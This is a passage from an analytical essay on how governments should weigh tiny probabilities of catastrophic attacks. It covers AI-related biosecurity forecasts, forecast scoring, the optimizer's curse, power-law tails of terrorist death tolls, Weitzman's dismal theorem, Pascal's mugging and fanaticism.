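In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. It asked about a danger closer to the ones that governments screen for, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments.

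Most participants thought that AI would not reach this level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Most of them were therefore wrong about one of the main inputs to the 0.3% forecast, and the experts' own answers imply a figure nearer 1.5%.

The experts also estimated how much some precautions would help. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI allowed half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These precautions would cut the estimated risk by about two-thirds and apply to only a small number of buyers and a few products.

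GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches estimates of similar size using a different method, which combines past cases, expert opinion and reference classes. It puts the yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helped them plan an attack. The report equates the increase with 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Since the probability rises by 0.85 percentage points, this implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

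The agreement between the two is only partly reassuring, because both rely partly on expert opinion, and the experts may share the same mistakes. Ten years without such an epidemic wouldn't settle the question either, since the chance of that would be 97% if the yearly risk were 0.3% and 86% if it were 1.5%.

### Grading forecasts of rare events

In 1884 J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes in 18 districts of the United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, puts all the forecasts into one table:

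| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were correct 96.6% of the time. G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

The forecasts were still useful. Finley's sensitivity was 55% and the false-positive rate 2.6%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 21 and a PPV of 28% for an event with a base rate of under 2%. Gilbert and the philosopher C. S. Peirce each proposed a fairer score within months. Gilbert left out the 2,680 correct forecasts of "no tornado", which were easy, and subtracted the hits expected from random forecasting, which gave Finley 0.216 out of 1. Peirce subtracted the false-positive rate from the sensitivity, which gave 0.523. Always forecasting "no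 tornado" scores zero on both. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit from a forecast. If a correct warning saves B and a false one costs C, Finley's warnings were worth having when B was at least 2.6 times C.

Even meteorologists can commit the base-rate fallacy. The odds of a tornado were about 45 times higher when Finley forecast one than when he didn't. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, takes this to mean that the odds of a tornado forecast being right were 45 to 1. They were actually 28 to 72, so most of the warnings were false alarms.

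Gilbert and Peirce could score Finley's forecasts because 51 tornadoes happened. If none had, nobody could have calculated the sensitivity. For forecasts that give a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if nothing happens | Score if the event happens |
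|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.998001 |
| 1 in a million | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 |

The two forecasts differ by a factor of 1,000, which could easily lead to opposite decisions about a programme that would cost $1 billion. But if the event doesn't happen, their scores differ by only a millionth. Raising a forecast from 60% to 61% for an everyday event that does happen improves the score by nearly 8,000 times as much. A forecaster can therefore score very well overall while estimating tiny probabilities very badly.

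Other scoring rules penalize a confident mistake more heavily. Under the logarithmic score, for example, the penalty when an event happens is 13.8 for a forecast of one in a million and 6.9 for a forecast of one in 1,000. But this score also separates the two forecasts clearly only if the event happens. If the true probability is one in 1,000 for each question, then by the rule of three we need about 3,000 independent questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such event.

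Researchers can test some estimates without waiting for the rare event itself. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a theory that predicts a disaster also predicts the right number of smaller, more common accidents. Researchers can also simulate a world in which the rare events occur. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) used simulations to test how well language models forecast quantities whose growth accelerates and may suddenly change course, as in epidemics. The more capable models made worse forecasts of the range of outcomes. Better AI forecasters may therefore be least helpful for predicting rare threats.

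### Why the threats chosen for action look too large

A government usually estimates many threats and acts on the ones that seem worst. Even if its estimates are right on average, the highest is likely to be too high, because a threat often reaches the top of the list partly through error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and illustrates it with a choice among three options that are all worth zero, where each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If someone picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average.

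The optimizer's curse is weaker when one option really is better than the others, but the original paper overstated how much weaker. A year later, *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reported an error in the original simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as first published. At three standard deviations apart, the best option is nearly always chosen and the average shortfall is only 0.07.

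The highest of several estimates tends to be too high, and the error grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes that with 30 options, the highest estimate is about two standard deviations too high. Suppose that 30 possible kinds of attack each have a true expected loss of $100 million a year, and that the analysts' estimates have a standard deviation of $30 million. Their highest estimate will be about $160 million. A programme that completely removed that threat for $130 million a year would seem to save $30 million a year but would actually lose $30 million.

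Analysts estimating tiny probabilities are more likely to be wrong by some factor than by some fixed amount. If the 30 threats are equally unlikely and the estimates are typically out by a factor of ten in either direction, the highest estimate will typically be about 100 times too high. Even without a ranking, an advocate who looks through dozens of scenarios for one that justifies a programme will tend to find one whose probability somebody has overestimated.

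The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average of the group:

adjusted estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

Here w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If the true values vary as much as the errors, w is a half, and an estimate of $160 million in a group that averages $100 million becomes $130 million. If all the threats are equally serious, w is zero and the ranking reflects only the errors. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says that its author published a paper with much the same Bayesian approach a year after Smith and Winkler, and that only three others cited it in 20 years.

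The adjustment raises low estimates as well as lowering high ones, so a government that ignores everything at the bottom of its list is probably ignoring some threats it has underestimated. The argument about flawed models is also a reason to raise extremely low estimates. But to make the adjustment, an analyst has to decide which threats belong in the group and how much they really differ, which is the reference class problem again.

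### Doing nothing also assumes a probability

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment, argues that, despite these difficulties, officials have no alternative to rough and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

This is right, and it's easy to put in numbers. Take a programme that costs $1 billion a year and would remove a fifth of the risk of a $100 billion attack. Its break-even probability is 5%. A government that rejects it on cost-benefit grounds is behaving as if the true figure were below 5%, whether or not anyone has written one down. But a government that adopts it is behaving as if the figure were above 5%, and has just as little evidence. The argument shows that officials can't avoid making a judgement about p. It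 gives them no reason to choose a high one. (Whether they should act on a probability that they agree is tiny is a separate question.)

The usual way to handle a rough estimate is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with different inputs to see whether the answer changes. The next table varies the number of planners among the 10 million people and shows the yearly net benefit, excluding the cost of the computers, with and without the $20 that being monitored might cost each person.

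| Planners | Expected loss averted | Net benefit if monitoring costs people nothing | Net benefit at $20 per person |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $9 million | −$41 million | −$241 million |
| 3 | $27 million | −$23 million | −$223 million |
| 10 | $90 million | $40 million | −$160 million |
| 30 | $270 million | $220 million | $20 million |
| 100 | $900 million | $850 million | $650 million |

The programme fails either way if the police are confident that there are no more than five planners, and passes either way if they are confident that there are at least 28. In those cases, as in the comparison between cockpit barriers and air marshals, nobody needs a precise figure. Between six and 27 planners, the decision depends on the value of privacy, and officials at least know that this is what they disagree about.

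The method works less well when several inputs are wrong together. If any one of the number of planners, the cost of an attack or the share of planners whom investigators stop is a third lower than assumed, the saving falls from $90 million to $60 million, which still covers the $50 million cost of the false alarms. If all three are a third lower, the saving falls to $27 million and the programme loses money. An analyst who lowered each input by a third separately would miss this loss.

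Sensitivity analysis also can't find a mistake in the formula itself. An analyst can try 1 planner or 100, but the results won't show that the planners have stopped using the telephones that the programme monitors. Ord and colleagues argue more generally that a cautious risk assessment, which uses the most extreme values that fit the data, doesn't protect against an error in the theory, the model or the arithmetic.

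If the range is wide, the expected value depends mostly on its upper end. Suppose the police think 1, 10 and 100 planners are equally likely. The average is 37, which gives an expected saving of $333 million and, at a cost of $20 per person, a net benefit of $83 million. The programme passes an expected-value test, although it would lose at least $160 million in two of the three cases. It would have failed the test if the police had put the highest possibility at 50 instead of 100.

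## How the largest possible losses dominate the expected value

The running example has so far assumed that every successful attack costs $1 billion. But the losses in Mueller and Stewart's list range from $100 million for the Fort Hood shooting to $5 trillion for a nuclear bomb in New York, a factor of 50,000. The expected-value formula still works if L is the average loss per attack. However, a few huge attacks may account for much of that average, and the historical record may not contain any of them.

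### Power-law tails

A distribution of losses has a heavy tail when very large events are rare but carry much of the expected loss. The standard example is a power law. If m is the smallest loss that counts, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

The tail exponent, a, measures how quickly large losses become rare. If a is 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely to be exceeded, and if a is 2, it is a hundredth as likely.

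To get the expected loss from events larger than some threshold K, we multiply each loss x by its probability density, a × m^a / x^(a+1), and integrate from K upwards. If a is greater than 1, the result is

expected loss from events above K = a / (a − 1) × m^a × K^(1 − a)

Setting K equal to m gives the average of all losses, which is m × a / (a − 1). Dividing the first result by this average gives

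share of expected loss from events above K = (m / K)^(a − 1)

The table applies these formulas to events more than 1,000 times the minimum size.

| Tail exponent | Average loss, as a multiple of the minimum | Events over 1,000 times the minimum | Their share of the expected loss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.0 | 2 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1% |
| 1.4 | 3.5 | 1 in 16,000 | 6% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |

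With an exponent of 1.1, half of the expected loss comes from the largest one in 2,000 attacks. A record of 500 attacks would have a 78% chance of containing none that large. The average loss in such a record would typically be about 5.5 times the minimum loss, which is half the true average, and an analyst could not detect the error from the record.

At an exponent of 1 or below, the integral grows without limit and the average is infinite. Real losses have a ceiling, if only because the number of people who could die is limited, so the true average is finite, but its value depends largely on that ceiling. With an exponent of 0.5, the average is 62 times the minimum if no loss can exceed 1,000 times the minimum, and about 2,000 times the minimum if the ceiling is a million times the minimum.

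### The sizes of terrorist attacks

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, tested whether death tolls from terrorist attacks follow a power law. Their database covered attacks worldwide from 1968 to June 2006. The 9,101 attacks that killed at least one person killed 4.35 people on average. The September 11, 2001 attack on New York, which the database lists separately from the other attacks that day, killed 2,749 people, about 7% of all the deaths in the record.

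They found that a power law with a probability density exponent of 2.38 fitted the 547 attacks that killed 12 or more people. The tail exponent is 1 less, or 1.38. They concluded that 9/11 belonged to the same distribution as smaller attacks and was not a statistical outlier.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the chance that an attack killing at least 2,749 people would happen somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007. The simplest version of their calculation starts with the 994 recorded attacks that killed at least ten people. With a tail exponent of 1.4, each has a (10/2,749)^1.4 chance, or about one in 2,600, of killing at least 2,749. The expected number of such attacks is therefore 0.38, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

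Their full method also allows for uncertainty about the exponent. They removed the New York attack from the data, so that it couldn't influence the estimate of its own probability, and drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks. They then fitted a power law to the tail of each sample and averaged the resulting probabilities. They repeated this with two other distributions that also fit the data.

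| Model of the tail | Chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11, 1968–2007 | 90% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Power law, starting point estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Estimates of 11% to 35% over 40 years imply one such attack somewhere in the world every 90 to 340 years. This rate still has to be adjusted to give p, because it covers the whole world and, as Clauset and Woodard point out, their data already reflect whatever governments did to prevent attacks. For economically developed countries alone, their estimate was 3% when they fitted all deadly attacks and 22.5% when they fitted only those with ten or more deaths.

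The three types of model put the chance of another such attack in 2012–2021 at 19% to 46% if the number of deadly attacks stayed at about 2,000 a year, and at 4% to 12% if it fell to 400. Ten years without such an attack would do little to show which model was right, since even the most pessimistic model gave a 54% chance of that outcome at 2,000 attacks a year.

Several statisticians criticised the method in the same journal. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested it on simulated data where the true probability was known. The method's 90% ranges should have contained that probability 90% of the time, but in two of the six set-ups they did so only 64% and 71% of the time. According to Paddock (2013), in an *Editorial* introducing the debate, others questioned the assumption that attacks are independent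 and all come from one unchanging distribution.

More data haven't settled the matter. *Spatio-temporal extreme event modeling of terror insurgencies* (2021) uses a database of more than 190,000 attacks but finds too few in the United States and Britain for this kind of analysis, and it warns that many countries may have under-reported deaths before 2000. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (2026), which lets the distribution change over time, describes 9/11 as an extremely large outlier in daily deaths and attributes most of the later rise in deaths to the insurgency in Iraq.

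The choice of data also affects the exponent. For international attacks, in which the attacker and target come from different countries, Clauset and Woodard's figures imply a tail exponent of 0.93. At that exponent, the average death toll is about 14 if no attack can kill more than 10,000 people, but 57 if the only limit is the world's population. With a different database, they got a tail exponent of 1.91, at which very large attacks contribute little to the average.

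All of these exponents describe deaths, whereas L is a cost. By Mueller and Stewart's figures, 9/11 cost 2,000 times as much as the Fort Hood shooting but killed only about 230 times as many people. If the same relationship held for all attacks, costs would be proportional to deaths raised to the power of 1.4, and a tail exponent of 1.4 for deaths would become 1.0 for costs. Two attacks are far too few to establish such a rule, but if costs do grow faster than deaths, the average cost of an attack is even harder to estimate than the average death toll.

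### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) studied the damage from extreme climate change, a loss with no obvious ceiling. He asked how much people should give up now to be sure of having slightly more in a future that might be catastrophic. The answer depends on the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption, and his "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which that value has no upper limit.

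The argument starts by assuming that people are risk averse, meaning that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to them when they are poorer. If their coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, a commonly used value, the extra unit's worth quadruples each time their consumption halves.

Weitzman then supposes that nobody knows how variable future growth is. Growth may follow a normal distribution, which has a thin tail, but people have to estimate its standard deviation from limited data. Averaging over the possible standard deviations gives a distribution with a heavy, power-law tail. More data make extreme outcomes less likely, but no finite amount removes the heavy tail.

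Growth is measured on a logarithmic scale, so each further step down divides consumption by the same factor. On this scale, a disaster that destroys 99.995% of consumption is twice as large as one that destroys 99.3%. If the tail exponent for growth is 3, the probability of a disaster at least as bad as the larger one is only eight times smaller. But an extra unit of consumption is worth about 22,000 times as much after the larger disaster as after the smaller one. As disasters get worse, the value of an extra unit keeps rising faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite.

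Weitzman gets a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation ends. He ties this minimum to the value people place on avoiding that outcome, which he compares to the value of a statistical life. If civilisation is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption and risk aversion is 2, people should be willing to give up 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of its end. If it is worth only 100 times a year's consumption, the figure is 33%. Weitzman's main point is that the answer depends on a number nobody knows, and that choosing a limit for convenience hides this dependence without removing it. He makes an exception for cases where people have good reason to believe that total damage is limited.

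### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts the mathematics but argues that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000, an example of what decision theorists call fanaticism. Nordhaus thinks it more realistic to treat the loss of all consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, since real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be prohibitively expensive.

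The theorem also applies only if the tail is heavy enough for the level of risk aversion. Nordhaus estimated how heavy the tail of economic disasters is from declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for ten-year declines of more than roughly 15%, and about 2.4 for declines of more than 70%, although the most extreme observations all came from Liberia. Nordhaus concludes that with an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to apply, which is more than economists normally observe. (Risk aversion of 3 would be enough if we measure the exponent as he does in his graph.) Weitzman's own choice of 2 for risk aversion is below both thresholds, but not far below the exponent for the worst declines. Past national disasters are also an uncertain guide to a global one, because a country in crisis can usually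 trade with others or get help from them.

Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics, and it seems right to apply his work to security in the same way. The theorem doesn't support monitoring people to prevent hijackings or bombings. Even a nuclear explosion in New York would leave most of the world economy intact, so the loss is limited and Weitzman's exception applies. The theorem could be relevant to an engineered pandemic or to the inventions that Bostrom fears, if they could end civilisation. Weitzman lists pandemics, biotechnology, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems among the other possible catastrophes, though he found climate change more worrying than any of them.

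Extreme losses are hard to estimate from limited data for every kind of attack. Nordhaus suggests repeating the analysis with rarer and rarer events included to see whether the answer settles down. With a tail exponent of 1.4, counting attacks up to 1,000 times the minimum size captures 94% of the expected loss, so larger ones add little. With an exponent of 1.1, the same cutoff captures only half, and a cutoff of a million times the minimum still leaves out a quarter.

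### Predicting an attack and predicting the loss

Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2019) argues in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that someone can be good at forecasting whether an event will happen and still know little about how much damage to expect. His example is the bank Morgan Stanley, which tried to protect itself against a "collapse" in real estate in 2007. Its position would make money in a mild decline but lose heavily in a severe one.

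Suppose that a forecaster correctly puts the probability of a loss greater than K at P. Multiplying P by K understates the expected loss, because most losses above K are larger than K. For a power law, the correct figure is

expected loss from events above K = a / (a − 1) × K × P

Multiplying a loss threshold K by the probability P of exceeding it underestimates the expected loss from events beyond K. For a normal distribution, the correct figure is less than 10% above K × P when P is one in 1,000, and the gap shrinks further for rarer events. For a power law with an exponent of 1.16, the correct figure is more than seven times K × P. A forecast of P isn't enough to determine which correction to use.

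The probability of an attack and the expected loss can move in opposite directions. If a country halved the number of attacks but the tail exponent fell from 1.4 to 1.1, the expected loss would rise by more than half. Taleb also shows that uncertainty about the exponent raises the expected loss. If the exponent is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.7, the average loss is 6.7 times the minimum, almost twice the 3.5 times an analyst would get from the midpoint of 1.4.

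Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments Taleb had attacked, replied with two colleagues in *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). They say the tournaments never aimed to measure extreme losses. The questions were about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening in the near future, and they concede that their methods will probably help less with rarer ones. But they argue that a government can't prepare for every disaster someone imagines, and that ranking disasters requires probabilities, whether or not they are stated. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%.

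*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a "war" can kill 200 people or a million, so the probability of a war means little without a size. It also says that the tail exponent is well below 1 for both wars and pandemics, which would make the expected loss infinite if losses had no upper limit. These exponents are disputed. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) shows that the estimated exponent for epidemics rises above 1 when the fit includes only the largest ones, and that data from a log-normal distribution, which always has a finite average, would show the same pattern. For wars, Clauset and colleagues cite a density exponent of about 2, which means a tail exponent of about 1.

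Each side is right about one part of the formula. Raising P from 1% to 10% multiplies the expected loss by ten, whatever the exponent, while lowering the exponent from 1.4 to 1.1 roughly triples it. Tetlock and Taleb could both get some of what they want by asking forecasters about several sizes of attack. A 1% chance of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills more than 10,000 would imply a tail exponent of 1.0. If the second chance were 0.04%, the exponent would be 1.4. But tournaments can't check differences as small as the one between 0.1% and 0.04%.

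### Whether monitoring stops the largest attacks

A heavy tail raises L, which advocates of monitoring can fairly cite in their favour. But the argument multiplies L by a single risk reduction, r, which assumes that the programme stops the same fraction of attacks of every size. If it doesn't, its benefit depends on which attacks it stops. Nordhaus makes a similar point about asteroids, arguing that the worst collisions should not affect policy if no policy could prevent them, however much they add to the expected loss.

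The next table compares a programme that stops a fifth of attacks up to 1,000 times the minimum size with one that stops a fifth of attacks larger than that.

| Attacks that the programme reduces by a fifth | Expected loss removed, exponent 1.4 | Expected loss removed, exponent 1.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 1,000 times the minimum | 19% | 10% |
| Over 1,000 times the minimum | 1% | 10% |

With an exponent of 1.1, the two programmes are equally valuable, but out of 500 attacks, one would prevent about 100 and the other would probably prevent none, because the attacks it could stop are so rare.

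An agency that has caught many small plotters has therefore not shown that it would catch someone planning a catastrophe. It might do better against large plots, which usually need more people, money and time and so create more chances for detection. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) describes a theory by Clauset, Young and Gleditsch in which states and terrorists compete over which planned attacks take place, and larger plans are exponentially less likely to succeed. If larger plans fail because existing police work already stops most of them, mass monitoring has fewer left to prevent. The agency might also do worse against large plots, because the most capable attackers may be the hardest to catch, and someone using Bostrom's hypothetical invention would have no accomplices to contact.

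*The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) argues that, where a power law holds, common events can provide information about some aspects of very rare ones, as small earthquakes help seismologists study large ones. This may help officials estimate how often large attacks happen. It is less useful for estimating how many of them a programme would stop, because attackers, unlike earthquakes, try to avoid detection.

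Counting large attacks before and after the programme starts would take too long to show whether it works. If a country suffers one catastrophic attack every 50 years on average, stopping a fifth of them would lengthen the average gap to about 62 years.

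## Whether tiny probabilities of catastrophe should decide policy

The last premise of the argument for monitoring everyone is that a government should adopt any measure whose expected benefit exceeds its cost. Some people reject this rule because they think a terrible enough catastrophe demands action however unlikely it is. Others think some probabilities are too small to act on, no matter how bad the outcome.

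### Treating 1% as a certainty

In a 2006 book on American counterterrorism, the journalist Ron Suskind described a November 2001 briefing for Vice President Dick Cheney. Officials were worried that a Pakistani scientist was offering nuclear expertise to al-Qaeda. According to Suskind, Cheney said that even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon called for the same response as a certainty. This became known as the one percent doctrine.

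Mueller and Stewart put the loss from a nuclear bomb in a port at $1 trillion. If the explosion has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the government should spend no more than that to remove the risk. Under Cheney's doctrine, the government would treat the explosion as certain and spend up to $1 trillion. For 20 such threats, the doctrine would justify spending $20 trillion, nearly twice what the American economy produced in 2001, against an expected loss of $200 billion. The chance of an explosion was also lower than Cheney's 1%, which was the chance that the scientists were helping.

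A milder version of the doctrine is easier to defend. By the threshold formula, a suspicion that is 1% likely to be right is worth acting on if a correct response saves at least 99 times what a mistaken one costs. Questioning the scientists would easily pass that test. A $500 billion war to prevent a $1 trillion explosion would fail it, because the war would be worthwhile only if the explosion were at least 50% likely. The doctrine gives no way to distinguish between the two responses, because it leaves out the probability.

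The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. His 2002 article "Probability Neglect" cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, people would typically pay $1 and $18. Sunstein argues that terrorism affects people as the shock did, so the public demands protection from the worst case regardless of its probability. He accepts that fear is itself a harm that a government may try to reduce.

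Probability neglect can also make people do too little. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites a study in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive probability was one in 100 as when it was one in a million.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying by the probability avoids Cheney's mistake, but it can go wrong when there is no limit to the stakes that someone can claim. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, shows how in a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun. (Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem in a blog post two years earlier.)

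The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to bring back ten times as much the next day. Pascal thinks there may be a one-in-1,000 chance that the mugger is honest, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal still refuses, because a stranger is much less likely to deliver 20,000 livres than 100. If his doubts always grow at least as fast as the promises, no offer will be worth taking.

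The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion. If Pascal makes a mistake, it is here, because his probability no longer falls as the promise grows. He values 10 livres as much as one happy day, and he cares about happy days without limit. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion of them. The expected gain is 100 happy days and the wallet is worth only one to Pascal, so he hands it over.

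An advocate of surveillance argues like Pascal's mugger when they increase the size of an imagined disaster without lowering its probability. An official who doubts that a programme is worth its cost to prevent an attack that kills 1,000 people should ask for separate evidence about an attack that kills a billion.

If only people alive today count, the possible harm also has a limit. A one-in-10-quadrillion chance of killing all 8 billion of them equals less than a millionth of one expected death. A result like Pascal's requires counting something with no known limit, such as everyone who might be born in the future. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* does this in a story about a stranger in a pub who wants Pascal to buy a pint. The stranger relies on the minute chance that an everyday action will change humanity's long-term future, rather than claiming magic powers.

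### Why every rule has a cost

Pascal's reasoning is an example of fanaticism, which Wilkinson defines as the view that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some finite benefit is so large that that probability of getting it is better than the sure benefit. Applied to losses, fanaticism implies that a government should accept any certain harm, including permanent surveillance of everyone, to remove a tiny chance of a bad enough catastrophe.

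Fanaticism sounds absurd, but the alternatives have problems too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are about to die and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night, with less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years.

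Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must do one of three things:

- It can approve of the whole series of swaps. They call such a theory reckless, which means nearly the same as fanatical.
- It can reject one of the swaps. They call such a theory timid, because it allows a slight drop in probability to outweigh any increase in the prize.
- It can say that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first. This gives up transitivity, the principle that a chain of improvements must end with something better than it started with.

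The St Petersburg gamble is a problem for recklessness. It pays 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. On a reckless theory, you should exchange whatever prize you won for another go. Recklessness also implies that any chance of an infinite reward is better than any finite reward, so a reckless person should give up everything for a remote chance of eternal life.

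The most natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value. Suppose 10 billion happy years would come very close to the limit, and compare two coin tosses. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. With such a limit, the first toss is better, because the extra happy years add less value than the extra second of misery removes. A limit on how bad disasters can get would mean that further deaths hardly mattered once enough people had died. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity about bad outcomes is even harder to defend than timidity about good ones.

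Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. Suppose you would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than have a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of people. If you would not also prefer to save one life for certain, your preference depends on scale, because multiplying both options by 1,000 reverses your choice. If you always prefer the certain benefit, however small, then between one in a billion and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, where a trivial benefit at the higher probability is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

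Wilkinson also argues that, on some theories that avoid fanaticism, adding the same amount of value to every possible outcome can change which option is best. A government's best choice today could then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, even though the government can't affect them. The philosophers Russell and Goodsell have objected to this argument, and Wilkinson defends it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

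These arguments make fanaticism hard to dismiss in theory. But it is relevant to policy only when the probability is tiny and the stakes are practically unlimited, so it isn't fanatical to guard against a 1% chance of a $100 billion attack.

Maximizing expected value is also easier to justify for ordinary risks, because it works out well over many decisions. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. A government that takes 1,000 independent precautions, each with a 1% chance of being needed, will need about ten of them. This justification is much weaker when the probability is one in a million. If 200 governments each took ten such precautions a year for a century, there would still be only an 18% chance that any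 of them would be needed.

### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we should do this, partly because each of us lives only once and has too little time for long shots to succeed. Nicholas Smith argues that doing so is permissible but not required, because nobody can calculate every probability with unlimited precision. Wilkinson replies that if a margin of error lets us ignore one small probability, the same reasoning lets us ignore one twice as large, and so on until we can ignore everything.

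*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) lists several suggested cut-offs. The Comte de Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day. The Marquis de Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because nobody worried about that difference. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people may reasonably choose different figures. The table applies these cut-offs to Pascal's mugger and to the example of 10 million people.

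| Cut-off | Mugger keeps the promise (1 in 10 quadrillion) | Unscreened person is planning an attack (1 in 1 million) | Flagged person is planning an attack (1 in 1,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Ignore | Ignore | Count |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | Ignore | Count | Count |

Under any of the three cut-offs, Pascal would keep his wallet. But an agency that applied Buffon's or Condorcet's to one person at a time would ignore all 10 million people, even though ten of them are planning attacks. Dividing time into hours has the same effect, because a 1% chance of an attack this year is only about a one in 876,000 chance in any given hour. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with Kosonen, gives the example of a pandemic that wipes out humanity between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055. The risk may be tiny in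 that hour and in every other hour, but it would be mad to ignore the total.

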